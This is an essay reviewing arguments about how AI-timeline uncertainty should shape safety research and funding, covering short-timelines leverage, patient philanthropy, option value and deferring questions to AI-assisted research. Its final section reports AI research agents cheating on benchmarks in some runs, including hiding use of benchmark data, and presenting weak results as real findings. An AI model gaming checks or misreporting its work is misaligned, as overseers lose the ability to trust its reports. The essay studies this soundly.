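Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, argued in a 2026 comment on Ord's "Broad Timelines" that most people should focus on short timelines, or at least that most of the labour, weighted by quality, should. He puts the chance that AI research and development is fully automated at maybe 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five. These numbers are close to his view before deferring to other experts, which he thinks would make his median somewhat later but not change it much.

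The case for prioritising short-timelines work depends heavily on the probability of early arrival. If there is a 50% chance of arrival within five years, work aimed at that period needs only slightly more leverage than work aimed at later ones. Ord gives about a one-in-five chance that transformative AI, which is a higher bar, arrives within five years. On his numbers, short-timelines work would need more than four times the leverage. He told Wiblin (2026) in an 80,000 Hours interview that such work does have the advantages of being more concrete and more neglected, but he rejects blanket advice to work only on projects that will produce results within a year or two.

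Greenblatt's first reason for thinking that early-arrival scenarios offer higher leverage is that they are neglected. Ord objects that people who work on AI safety are already hedging strongly against an early arrival, and may even be betting on one, though he isn't sure. A commenter on Ord's essay disagrees, saying that much research on problems other than alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) assumes long timelines, and that almost no reports discuss how to solve those problems if AI came soon.

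The 1/r term depends on the total work done by the deadline, so the amount under way today doesn't settle this. Some of today's short-timelines work will still be useful in ten years and will count towards the later total too. That total can therefore be larger even if everyone is now preparing for an early arrival. Crowding becomes a serious objection if only a few good projects can be finished in time and those already have enough staff.

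Another of Greenblatt's reasons is that plans for the near future are easier to target well, because less will have changed. But one participant in *What considerations influence whether I have more influence over short or long timelines?*, a forum discussion that Kokotajlo started in 2020, argued that although a decision's effects are easier to predict over a short period, the decision also can't change very much in that time. Kokotajlo replied that, if timelines are short, all the important events happen in the next few years. This is a good answer for people who can influence those events, but less useful to a student who will still be in training when they happen.

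Greenblatt also thinks that an early arrival is riskier, and that most interventions have more leverage when the risk is higher. He says that this depends on his views about the risk and about which interventions are best. It is true only up to a point. Suppose some piece of work would raise the odds of a good outcome by a tenth:

| Chance of a good outcome without the work | Gain in percentage points |
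|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1 |
| 10% | 0.9 |
| 50% | 2.4 |
| 80% | 1.5 |

If the chance of a good outcome is 50% with an early arrival and 80% with a late one, safety work does about 1.6 times as much good in the early case. If the chances are 10% and 50%, it does less than half as much good in the early case as in the late one. Kokotajlo made a similar point in 2020 about "warning shots", meaning AI accidents that alert people to the danger before it is too late. He thought that if the chance of success were 1% without them and 10% with them, he would probably do more good by focusing on cases where they happen.

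Researchers disagree about whether an early arrival would be more dangerous. Kokotajlo thought in 2020 that progress was more likely to be sudden if AI came late, partly because more computer hardware would have accumulated by then. Forethought, by contrast, expects a late arrival to be more gradual and less likely to end in an AI takeover.

Greenblatt's last reason for higher leverage is that people think more concretely about the near future, which he expects to reduce some cognitive biases. He doesn't estimate how large this benefit is. The same tendency could also bias people towards short-timelines work. Cotton-Barratt suspected that the appeal of close, concrete problems might lead people to give them too much attention. A plan for the next two years may feel more convincing than a plan for the next fifteen simply because its details are easier to imagine.

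Greenblatt adds that work aimed at short timelines usually remains useful if AI comes late, and generally does little harm then, while work aimed at long timelines is less likely to help if AI comes early. If he is right, people who plan for an early arrival and turn out to be wrong lose relatively little. Some examples fit this pattern. In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney judges that US government policy work matters on nearly all timelines, while growing the AI safety community best suits medium and long ones.

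However, some short-timelines work could do lasting damage. Export controls on AI chips may slow China for a few years, but they also encourage it to build its own chip industry, and Ord suggests that by 2035 this may have helped it get ahead. Similarly, a group that compromises its principles to please the current government may gain little if AI arrives under a different one. Greenblatt's claim seems to hold best for technical research and least well for policies that other countries or political parties will react to.

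The counterargument Greenblatt finds most persuasive is that a large share of effort should go towards making the future very good, rather than only preventing a catastrophe, and that this work has more leverage if AI comes late. Greenblatt currently disagrees with both claims but is very uncertain. Someone who accepted both could agree with him about how to prevent an AI takeover and still spend most of their time preparing for a late arrival.

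## The view that money and commitments should be held back

A year before Cotton-Barratt published his models, Ord argued for putting off most direct work. *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014) covers all dangers that could end humanity or ruin its long-term prospects, including AI. Ord thought people should spend the next decade mainly on choosing a direction and building capacity, and leave most research on particular dangers until later. Others have since made a similar case for holding back money, and economists have a general theory of when to put off an irreversible decision.

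### Why later research may be better aimed

Ord calls the problem nearsightedness. Someone who spends ten years on ways to make self-improving AI safer may then find that AI was not the biggest danger, that another part of AI safety mattered more, that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that policy was more important. In any of these cases, she would have achieved more by starting later.

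Ord thought it "quite plausible" that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. He gave no data for this, but it doesn't take any very large risk to produce such a figure. If each of those four disappointments had an independent 44% chance of happening, and any one of them made the research worthless, about a tenth of its expected value would be left. Ord also expected later researchers to have better tools. (Those tools now include AI systems that do research themselves, which has become a separate argument for waiting.)

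Some work is more valuable early. Ord's first example is *course setting*, which means checking whether a movement is heading in the wrong direction and correcting it if so. The earlier this happens, the more later work benefits. The same is true of self-improvement, such as a degree used for the rest of a career, or a change that makes an organisation less likely to collapse. Growth can matter even more. Ord thought an hour spent early on recruiting people to a cause could produce a hundred hours of later work. However, recruitment slows once the most interested people have joined, and very fast growth might change a movement's values.

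Ord was least sure about *serial depth*. Some work has to be done in sequence, like building the storeys of a skyscraper, so adding people at the end can't make up for a late start. This is a reason to begin some research early, but he didn't know how early. The examples he knew from business suggested a couple of years at most.

Ord accepted that early research can help indirectly. It may show whether a danger is real, make a subject respectable enough to attract academics, or give donors and recruits something concrete to support. He doubted that a movement could last long with only abstract ideas.

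Ord's advice depended on having plenty of time. He cited a survey of 174 experts in which the median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among respondents from the "Top 100" AI researchers. That left 25 to 35 years. He imagined that the best career advice might change over the decades from recruitment and course setting, to building up flexible resources such as money and influence, to technical work. His median today is 2038, for a more demanding kind of AI. The date is about the same, but the time left has fallen from roughly 26 years to 12. By his reasoning, direct research should have a much larger share of people's effort now than in 2014, and people who expect transformative AI in 2028 should be close to the end of that sequence.

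### Investing now and giving later

Money is useful whichever danger turns out to matter most, so nearsightedness is less of a problem for people who save it. *Discounting for patient philanthropists*, by the economist Philip Trammell (2020), studies how much a donor should spend now and how much to invest for later projects, and takes seriously the possibility of waiting for centuries. In *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, MacAskill (2020) calculates that money earning 5% a year above inflation would grow about 17,000-fold in 200 years. If the world economy grew one percentage point a year more slowly than the money, the donor's share of the world economy would still become seven times as large.

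Investing lets a donor do more good later only if returns outpace the cost of helping people, which rises as they become richer. Trammell explained why returns should usually stay ahead in an 80,000 Hours interview with Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020), *How becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to do far more good*. Suppose investors will give up $1 today for $1.06 next year, while the cost of providing a given benefit rises by 4%. They demand the remaining 2% or so for having to wait. A donor who doesn't mind waiting can collect it and do about 2% more good for each year of delay. Over a century, this would make the donation nearly seven times as effective.

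The gain from waiting has to be weighed against the chance that the money never does any good. *Reverse engineering the philanthropic discount rate* lists three ways this could happen, which are a catastrophe, someone seizing the money, or its managers drifting from the donor's values. With the figures above, a combined risk of about 1.9% a year would cancel that gain.

*Two arguments against patient philanthropy* objects that poor people who receive cash today can invest it themselves. At 7% a year, $10 billion would become $8.68 trillion in a century. If the recipients would rather spend the money, a donor who invests it instead is putting the donor's patience above their preferences. This is a fair objection to holding back cash gifts but not research grants, because a researcher who invested the grant would not be doing the research.

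Trammell also argues for waiting because people may learn as much in the next 200 years as they did in the last 200. A donor 200 years ago could not have known that bed nets would prevent malaria. MacAskill illustrates the value of better judgement with a donor who has a 60% chance of using some money well and a successor who has an 80% chance. Passing the money on raises its expected value by a third.

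Trammell also counts recruitment as investment, as Ord does, but only if the recruits go on to invest or recruit others. A campaign whose recruits spend everything the following year delays the spending by only a year. It may also add less than it seems to, because the people easiest to recruit would probably have done something similar anyway. Wiblin worried that a group devoted to recruiting would look like a Ponzi scheme and might never learn how to get anything done. Trammell replied that a group should still take cheap opportunities to do good or to learn as it grows, and that diminishing returns would eventually make spending more attractive than further growth.

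How long a funder should hold money back also depends on other funders. *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell, 2021) models two funders who support the same cause but differ in patience. In the simplest version, the impatient funder pays for everything before a certain date and the patient one pays for everything after it. The patient funder has little reason to add to years that are already well funded when later years would otherwise have nothing. If most of the money belongs to impatient funders, a law requiring a small patient funder to pay out a minimum each year would be almost as bad, by that funder's standards, as confiscating its whole budget.

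Different timelines should have a similar effect to different levels of patience, since a funder who expects transformative AI in 2028 will place little value on grants made in 2035. So a small funder with longer timelines, in a field where most others are spending quickly, might do best to save nearly everything. However, the funders in Trammell's model have fixed budgets, and no new funders appear. If AI becomes more alarming, AI safety could attract a lot of new money, which would leave later years less short of funds than the model implies.

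### Whether this is the most influential time

A donor who expects returns to stay ahead of costs should still spend now if today's opportunities are unusually good. In a forum post, MacAskill (2019), *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, wrote that many of the longtermists he knew would put the chance that this century is the most influential ever above 30%. Longtermists think an action's value depends mainly on its effects on the very distant future. In his 2020 paper he argues that this century is quite unlikely to be anything like that influential.

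He defines the influence of a time as the expected good someone can do by spending a unit of resources on direct work at that time, rather than investing it. A time's influence depends on what people know as well as what is happening. A hunter-gatherer who could have changed all of later history, but had no way to find out how, would not count as influential.

MacAskill's first argument is about base rates. If a hundred trillion people will ever live, the chance that a randomly chosen person is among the million most influential is one in 100 million. To raise that to one in ten, a person would need evidence about ten million times as likely if the claim were true as if it were false. MacAskill notes that a randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance provides a factor of about 3. He doesn't believe informal arguments about AI could be millions of times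 stronger than that, so he thinks it more likely that people who feel uniquely influential have made a mistake. Li Si, an official in ancient China, made the same mistake when he urged his ruler to unify the country because this was the one moment in ten thousand ages.

The other argument is that influence has so far increased. A well-educated European in 1600 believed that witches could summon storms, had no useful ideas about preventing human extinction, and would have done more good by passing money on to people today. Even since 1970, scientists have discovered the risk of nuclear winter and philosophers have begun to study population ethics seriously. MacAskill expects this progress to continue, so that people in the future will use money better than anyone can now.

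MacAskill accepts that the present is unusual in some ways. Humanity still lives on one planet, and the world economy is growing faster than it can for long. Growth of 2% a year for 10,000 years would require 10<sup>19</sup> times today's output for every atom in the galaxy. When technology changes this fast, people are more likely to invent something that determines how the long-term future goes. But he thinks this could be equally true of any time in the next few centuries, in which case donors would still have a reason to wait.

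The base-rate argument against spending now is weaker than the figure of ten million suggests, because a donor only has to compare the present with times the money could realistically reach. Trammell told Wiblin and colleagues that spending now would make sense if this were the most important of the next ten centuries or so. If a donor starts by giving that a one in ten chance, evidence nine times as likely if it is true as if it is false would raise the chance to one half. The evidence about AI could plausibly be that strong, so a donor has to look at it in detail.

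### If AI makes this the decisive period

The main reply to patient philanthropy is that AI may soon permanently determine how the future goes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky are the best-known defenders of this position, which MacAskill calls the Value Lock-In view. On this view, whoever controls the first AI that greatly exceeds human intelligence could fix the values that guide civilisation from then on. If nobody controls it, the AI itself could do so. Money saved past that point would probably be useless.

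Trammell largely accepts this. He told Wiblin and colleagues that for people who expect transformative AI within about a decade, there is "a very important and fleeting opportunity for spending". Savings would also be wasted if AI went very well and made everyone so rich that they no longer needed philanthropy. On the other hand, AI might raise the return on savings, open up better ways to use them, or help institutions stay faithful to their founders for much longer. Trammell thought these possibilities didn't quite cancel out the case for spending.

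If transformative AI would make savings useless, then on the earlier figures, whether to wait depends heavily on when it is expected. If it has a 9% chance of arriving each year, every year of waiting lowers the expected good by about 7%, and the donor would need a return of about 14% to break even. The Forecasting Research Institute's medians imply a chance of less than 2% a year until 2039, which is close to the 1.9% at which waiting stops being worthwhile. A donor who shares the experts' views would therefore gain almost nothing by waiting, even before counting war, theft and changes of heart. Waiting for centuries makes sense only for someone who expects transformative AI much later than the experts do, or who thinks money will still matter after it arrives.

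Saving for a few years is easier to justify. Wiblin pointed out that this year may not be decisive even if the century is. If the critical year were 2057, donors today should be saving for it. Trammell said that even if the next 400 years were all unusually influential, he would invest the money and spend most of it towards the end of that period.

A donor who thinks the critical year for AI is 2032 could apply the same reasoning and keep much of the money until 2030 or 2031. But hiring a hundred times as many researchers in 2031 would not produce a hundred times as much research, partly because some research depends on earlier results that nobody would have produced yet. Trammell treats this mostly as a case of diminishing returns, which is a reason to spend something every year. It may be a more serious problem for safety research, since training a researcher can take longer than the time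 left before the critical year.

### Keeping a choice open

People may do better by waiting, even if their money doesn't grow, when today's opportunities will still be available later. In an example from MacAskill, a donor can do 1 unit of good today or pass the money to a successor, whose best option has a 10% chance of being worth 2 units and a 90% chance of being worth 0.5. The successor would do 0.65 units of good on average, so the donor should spend the money today. But if today's opportunity will still be there, the successor can take it if the new option turns out worse. Waiting is then worth 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1, or 1.1 units, so the donor should wait.

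Economists call the extra value of keeping a choice open *option value*. Arrow and Fisher developed the idea for environmental decisions in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), as did Claude Henry in a separate paper the same year. In the standard case, someone has to decide whether to develop a piece of wild land. Land left alone this year can still be developed next year, but development is permanent.

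*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) sets this out with two periods. B<sub>1</sub> and B<sub>2</sub> are the benefits in each period, followed by (1) if the land is developed and (0) if it is wild. E is the average over everything the owner might learn between the periods.

- Developing now gives B<sub>1</sub>(1) + E[B<sub>2</sub>(1)]
- Waiting and learning gives B<sub>1</sub>(0) + E[max(B<sub>2</sub>(0), B<sub>2</sub>(1))]
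- Waiting without learning gives B<sub>1</sub>(0) + max(E[B<sub>2</sub>(0)], E[B<sub>2</sub>(1)])

The option value is the second total minus the third. It can't be negative, because an owner who chooses after seeing the facts can always make the choice they would have made without them. It doesn't depend on the owner disliking risk.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck reached a similar result for business investment in a 1994 book. In their example, a firm can build a factory now or wait a year to see whether the price of its product rises or falls. The opportunity is like a call option on a share, which gives its holder the right, but not the duty, to buy later at a fixed price. The firm gives up its option if it builds now. Fisher shows that the value of postponing has the same mathematical form as the option value of wild land.

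Suppose an AI safety group could pay 10 units to set up a scheme for inspecting data centres. The scheme is equally likely to be worth 30 or 0, and the group can't recover the 10. If it acts now, the expected value is 0.5 × 30 − 10, or 5. If it first learns what the scheme is worth, it will pay only if the answer is 30, so the expected value is 0.5 × (30 − 10), or 10.

The group gets that 10 only if the window is still open when it learns the answer. If the window has a probability c of closing before then, waiting is worth 10 × (1 − c), which is more than the 5 from acting now only if c is below one half. If c is 20%, waiting is worth 8, so the group should wait. If c is 70%, waiting is worth 3, so the group should act now, even though it has a 50% chance of wasting its money.

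The more confident the group is that the scheme will work, the less it gains by waiting:

| Chance that the scheme works | Act now | Wait, if the window stays open | Wait only if the closing probability is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2 | 8 | 75% |
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 50% |
| 80% | 14 | 16 | 12.5% |
| 90% | 17 | 18 | about 6% |

Acting immediately can be justified even when the window will probably stay open, if the group is already fairly sure. If it is 90% sure, waiting would risk 18 units to avoid a 10% chance of wasting 10 units.

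A high option value is not always a reason to wait. At even odds and a closing probability of 40%, waiting is worth 6 if the group will learn the answer and 3 if it won't, so learning adds 3. But acting now is worth 5, so waiting gains only 1. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, explains that Arrow and Fisher's option value is what learning adds once someone has decided to wait (here 3), whereas Dixit and Pindyck's is the net gain from being able to wait (here 1). The group should use the second when deciding whether to wait.

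Such a project can have a negative loss from delay, meaning it gains value if it starts later. With a closing probability of 20%, the inspection scheme gains 3 units over the year, and the group can do something else in the meantime. A project like this should usually come after one that loses value with delay.

### What the group has to learn, and when

The OECD lists three conditions for this kind of option value: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. Without an opportunity to learn, the group will know no more next year than it does today, and waiting is worth 5 × (1 − c), which can't be more than the 5 from acting now. The same is true if a study will answer the question in two years but the legislature votes in one year.

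New information must also be reliable enough to change the decision. Suppose that next year an expert will say whether the scheme will work, and that she is right 80% of the time in either case. After a favourable report, acting is worth 0.8 × 30 − 10, or 14. After an unfavourable one it is worth −4, so the group would do nothing. Waiting is then worth 7, and beats acting now only if the closing probability is below about 29%. If the expert were right only two-thirds of the time, waiting would have no advantage, because the scheme would break even after an unfavourable report. A lot of AI policy research is probably no more reliable than that.

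The most awkward case for AI safety is when the window closes just as the action turns out to be needed. The inspection scheme might be worth 30 only if AI progress is fast, and fast progress might also end the chance to set it up. If the window never closes when progress is slow, an overall closing probability of 25% means a 50% chance of closing in the fast case. Waiting is then worth 0.5 × 0.5 × 20, or 5, the same as acting now. The group should therefore wait only if the overall probability is below 25%, rather than 50%. Emergency plans for an early arrival of transformative AI are likely to be in this position, because the clearest sign that people need them may come too late to prepare them.

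### Early actions that create options

In the wild-land example, leaving things alone keeps both choices open, but in other cases doing nothing can be irreversible. A government can remove pollution limits that turn out to be unnecessary, but it may not be able to restore an ecosystem that it failed to protect. Option value favours whichever action leaves more choices, and in AI policy that will sometimes be an action that people have to take now. For example, a temporary reporting rule might give regulators information they need to write a better permanent one.

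Making a commitment easier to reverse also weakens the case for waiting. Suppose the group could recover 8 of its 10 units if the inspection scheme failed. Acting now would be worth 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 2, or 9, and waiting would be better only if the closing probability were below 10%. Funders can get some of this benefit by paying grants in instalments, and legislators can put an expiry date on a law. But some losses may be impossible to recover, such as the trust of officials who backed a failed scheme.

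A small early action can also produce the information that the group would otherwise wait for. Suppose a pilot costs 2 units and shows whether the scheme will work before the window can close. Running it is worth 10 − 2, or 8. That is better than acting now, and better than waiting if the window has more than a 20% chance of closing. If nobody else will find out whether the scheme works, the pilot is better than waiting, however likely the window is to close.

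The same reasoning applies to building general capacity. Ord favoured creating advocates, money and political influence early because people could later use them for whatever turned out to matter most. A group with trained staff and good contacts can respond to an unexpected consultation, whereas one with only savings may need months to hire first. Capacity costs money to maintain, though, and is worth less if transformative AI arrives before the group can use it.

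## The view that some questions should be left to later AI-assisted research

In 2014, Ord argued for delaying most research, partly because later researchers would have better tools. If AI systems will soon do much of the research, the gain from waiting could be far larger than the factor of ten he suggested. It might make sense to leave some questions almost entirely to later researchers.

In *Which questions can't we punt?*, posted on the EA Forum on 23 February 2026, Forethought researcher Lizka Vaintrob argues that some questions in AI strategy should be left to later AI-assisted research. AI strategy is research on how the arrival of advanced AI may go and what people should do about it. To punt a question is to put it off, and a *deferrable question* is one that later researchers, with far more AI help, can answer in time.

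### Why later capacity affects what to study now

Strategy researchers have more open questions than time to answer them. Vaintrob and her co-authors expect that AI, along with more human attention, will eventually provide far more capacity for this work. Research done today may therefore be worth much less than it seems, because others would soon get much further on the same question. It keeps its value if it informs a decision that people must make before the extra capacity arrives, or if it makes that capacity arrive sooner or work better.

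They put the cut-off a month or two after capacity for strategy research reaches 100 times today's, which leaves a little time for the new capacity to produce results. A month of work at that rate would equal more than eight years at today's. Their "eyeballed guess" is that this will happen in about five years, with a range of 1.5 to 15. Counting from February 2026, that means 2031, with a range from the second half of 2027 to 2041.

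If returns to research are logarithmic, and people will do x units of work on a question without AI before AI adds another 100x, the value of one more unit falls from 1/x to 1/(101x), or by about 99%. A deferrable question would then have to be about 100 times as important as an urgent one to justify spending a researcher's next month on it.

So Vaintrob and her co-authors would postpone some questions that they think matter more in the end. They contrast their approach with "Big things first", in which researchers work out what will eventually matter most and study that. They think more strategy research should use their approach, but they don't want everyone to abandon the others.

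The argument assumes that AI progress is fairly continuous, so that small transformations usually come before big ones of the same kind. If AI jumped straight from today's systems to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human), researchers might never have a lot of AI help while the big decisions were still open. The order in which AI gains abilities also matters. If it becomes good at strategy research later than at most other things, a great deal could happen first, and today's researchers would have to prepare for all of it.

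### What to keep and what to postpone

For issues that belong to a later stage of AI development, Vaintrob and her co-authors would start by assuming that a question should wait, and make an exception only if someone has a reason to think it is timely. They apply this to several fields:

| Field | Worth doing now | Better postponed |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Rules for managing weaker AI systems | Legal systems for living alongside superintelligent agents |
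| AI safety | Making early systems safe enough to trust with harder problems | Plans that drop superintelligence into a world much like today's |
| Coups | Guarding against those that could happen soon, and building coalitions against later ones | Direct defences against coups that only much stronger AI makes possible |
| Space | Useful concepts, coalitions and some scoping | How to divide up galaxies and enforce the division |
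| AI welfare | Which systems might deserve moral concern, and when | Exactly how companies should respond to AI systems' reports about themselves |
| Deals with AI systems | Whether systems able to make deals will exist before people want to make them | Exactly what a misaligned AI would have to want in order to accept a deal |

They would spend much of the time this frees on questions about the next few years. They would ask which of society's checks and balances will stop working once AI does a large share of the work in government and the economy, since people need to repair these before they fail. They would also ask whether AI systems might seek power even before superintelligence, and which kinds of work people should try to automate first. They would look further ahead only to the point where the world economy has grown, say, a hundredfold, because they doubt that anyone can reason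 reliably backwards from anything later.

The rule has some general exceptions. It is nearly always worth asking when an issue will arise, since the answer determines whether other questions about it can wait. It can also be worth studying the unusual scenarios in which an issue expected to arise late arises early. Even for a question that should wait, they recommend a small amount of low-effort analysis, in case they have misjudged what can wait.

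They also keep some questions that have no deadline, such as how to characterise the way AI systems reason, or how beings of vastly different abilities could live together well. AI may be able to do research within existing concepts before it can devise good new ones, and some of this theory may need a long sequence of steps that extra labour can't speed up. One commenter on the post was sceptical because conceptual work is among the slowest and hardest to evaluate. That is a fair worry about its value today, but the same difficulties might make AI slow to take it over.

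The same commenter gave another reason to do some deferrable work now. People who have worked on a question know better what a good answer looks like, just as people find it easier to hire for a job they can do themselves. This would justify doing a few examples in each field, perhaps more than the first-pass answer Vaintrob and her co-authors have in mind.

### If the help might not come

In a comment on the post, Ord accepted the argument for questions that will certainly receive more than 100 times as much work before anyone needs the answer. But he thinks people can seldom be so sure. Suppose a question has a 50% chance of receiving that much later work and a 50% chance of receiving almost none. One more unit of work today then has its full value in half of the cases and about a hundredth of it in the other half. Its expected value is

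0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.505

so the prospect of AI help has only halved it. The best project of one kind is often more than twice as good as the best of another kind for a particular person, who should then stick with the deferrable question. At a 90% chance of later help, about a tenth of the value remains. That is a strong reason to work on something else, but in Ord's view it still isn't a filter that settles what to work on.

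The effect on a whole field is also milder than it first appears. Let p be the chance that later work makes today's redundant. With logarithmic returns, one more unit on a deferrable topic is worth about (1 − p)/x, where x is the work people do on it without AI. One more unit on an equally important topic that can't wait is worth 1/y, where y is the work that topic gets. A field gets the most from its researchers when these are equal, which happens when x = (1 − p)y. If the field has 30 researcher-years to divide between the two topics, the result is:

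| Chance that later work makes today's redundant | Value left in one more unit | Researcher-years for the deferrable topic |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | 10 |
| 90% | 11% | 2.7 |
| 99% | 2% | 0.3 |

Even at 90%, the deferrable topic gets a tenth as much work as the other. Ord thinks this is more than the minimal effort the post recommends, especially for topics that are more important or easier to make progress on.

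As in Cotton-Barratt's 2015 models, using the average amount of later work would be a mistake. At even odds, the average is about 50 times today's amount, which would suggest cutting the value of a unit of work by 98% when the correct cut is about 50%.

Ord noted that considering only overwhelming help or none was a simplification, and he wasn't sure how to relax it. Making the help less overwhelming changes the result little: replacing half of the chance of a hundredfold increase with a chance of a tenfold one raises the value left only from 51% to about 53%. Changing the no-help case has a much larger effect. The value left falls to about 13% if AI and other people would add at least three times today's work even when things go badly. Ord's conclusion therefore depends on some questions getting almost no later work.

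He gives several ways that could happen. AI might improve very quickly inside one company that never does this research, and outsiders might not have access to its tools. AI might become good at engineering long before it is good at conceptual or philosophical work. Or people might need the answer sooner than expected, because new ideas take time to win support.

The reply came from "Owen", presumably Cotton-Barratt, who has written several related pieces with Vaintrob. He agreed with the mathematics but doubted that the chance of AI help is best treated as a simple discount on a topic's value. Someone who works on a deferrable question is betting on worlds where timely help doesn't come, so they should ask how much good their work would do in those worlds.

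This could change the numbers substantially. If timely help is 90% likely, a question would normally keep a tenth of its value. It keeps half if a unit of work does five times as much good as usual when no help comes, and 2% if the work does a fifth as much. Cotton-Barratt expected the worlds without timely help to be significantly worse, but was unsure whether today's researchers have more or less leverage over them. Ord agreed that conditioning on those worlds is technically correct. He thought this was fairly easy within a project, by imagining that no AI advice will arrive, and harder when choosing between projects.

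Another possibility is to make timely help from AI more likely, which both of them consider important. Suppose there are 50 deferrable questions, each worth 10 units if answered in time, and nobody will answer them in time without AI. Raising the chance of timely help by one percentage point would then be worth 5 units, half as much as answering one question. One commenter wondered whether Forethought should do strategy research at all, rather than concentrate on handing it over to AI well. Doing the research might also help with the handover, since good human research could serve as training data for the AI that continues it.

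Ord and Cotton-Barratt also disagree about how sure anyone can be. Ord thinks a chance above 90% is reasonable for a few questions at most. Cotton-Barratt sees no such limit, because if AI brings enormous progress in many areas at once, some problems will become very easy long before people face others. Similarly, people before the industrial revolution might reasonably have predicted that the capacity for thinking about space strategy would grow greatly before anyone went to the Moon.

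The analogy works well for dividing up galaxies, because reaching them would take a huge amount of physical work after AI became good at research. It works less well for aligning superintelligence, which one company might have to do in a few months, under commercial pressure and with little outside help. The post lists much of the work on both problems as postponed, but Ord's doubts apply far more strongly to alignment.

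### Work that extra thinking can't speed up

Strategy research consists almost entirely of thinking, so more AI labour could greatly speed it up. Another commenter pointed out that other kinds of preparation have delays that thinking can't remove. The commenter's main example was monitoring and defences against biological threats, followed by building coalitions and spreading well-informed views on important topics.

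Suppose a monitoring network takes four years to build, and a serious biological danger will arrive in seven. Research on its design would take six months today, or a week with the AI help expected in five years. If designers wait for that help, the network will be ready in nine years, two years too late. The design therefore has to be finished within three years.

A question is deferrable only if there is enough time to get the help, find the answer and then act on it. In this example, that depends on the chance that the help will come within three years, which is quite possible, since the paper's range starts at 1.5 years. AI might also shorten construction, but it may do less to speed up permits, budgets and negotiations between governments.

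Persuading people can take as long as building something. If legislators need a year to become comfortable with an idea, an excellent answer that arrives a month before the vote comes too late. Vaintrob and her co-authors partly accept this. They think coalitions formed early may last well into the period of advanced AI, and they warn against assuming that everyone will quickly defer to AI advice. They therefore include coalition building among the things worth doing now, even for issues as remote as space governance.

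AI welfare is a harder case. One commenter agreed that the detailed questions can wait but thought other work on the subject was much better done now, to stop bad norms from becoming permanent. The public may also soon start to care about the issue for misleading reasons, and people already working on it could make that discussion saner. Although the research might be easier in ten years, people may have made up their minds by then.

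### Whether AI research labour is arriving

AI can already do some safety research well when a benchmark measures the result. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents based on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten faults in small language models. The faults included deception, agreeing with users' false beliefs, and obeying harmful requests disguised to get round safety training. For each fault, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour, saw its score and tried again.

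For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues also collected ideas on seven of the faults from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours on average. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not improve their performance.

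The comparison with humans is weaker than it sounds. The human researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results, whereas the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which will have been lucky. For three of the seven faults, no human idea scored above zero without damaging the model's general abilities. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison. They suggest that people could build the benchmarks, agents could search for promising methods, and people could then refine those methods.

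The results also depended on good benchmarks. When agents optimised only one benchmark for a fault, the improvement did not carry over to other benchmarks. Monitoring detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs, including attempts to hide the use of benchmark data. Chen and colleagues excluded those runs, but such cheating is much easier to spot when there are clear rules and code to inspect.

The same model did much worse on research with no score to optimise. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, computing credits and web access. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. They gave overall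 scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering without human help, and their initial hypotheses were close to those of the original authors. But they tested the hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as real findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. They raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

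Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on one of the papers with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in its own software, and nearly all the same failures appeared, which makes it less likely that the original setup caused them. Still, two papers are a tiny sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach, though Kirgis and colleagues consider the work bad enough that this hardly matters. They plan to test more papers and newer models.

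Neither experiment involved strategy research, but strategy is much closer to the second. Researchers have no benchmark for predicting which checks and balances will fail first, and they can't find out by experiment. The agents' worst failures, such as not recognising when a question had been adequately answered or when to start again, would be at least as damaging in strategy research. But Kirgis and colleagues tested agents working alone. A strategist who directs many agents and supplies the judgement herself could get a lot more done even if none of them could write a good paper on its own. The experiment also can't show what AI will be able to do in 2031.

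AI companies' accounts are more optimistic, but they are mostly about building AI. In July 2026 OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues note that the 81-page document OpenAI published about its models' capabilities and risks doesn't mention this. METR's guess about how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's progress is also hard for outsiders to check. Even if both claims are right, faster model development doesn't imply faster strategy research, and it could bring decisions forward without giving much extra help to the people who must prepare for them.

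*Can AI Do Strategy?*, the introduction to a special issue of *Strategy Science*, gives some reason to expect that order. It predicts that AI will enter business strategy where its performance is easiest to measure, rather than where the reasoning is deepest. If research on AI strategy follows the same pattern, forecasting and data analysis will probably become cheap well before judgements about what to aim for. Some technical safety work may then be easier to defer than much of strategy research. Unless people need the improvement now, a team that plans to spend a year making small models less sycophantic should ask whether AI agents will soon do it for a few hundred dollars.

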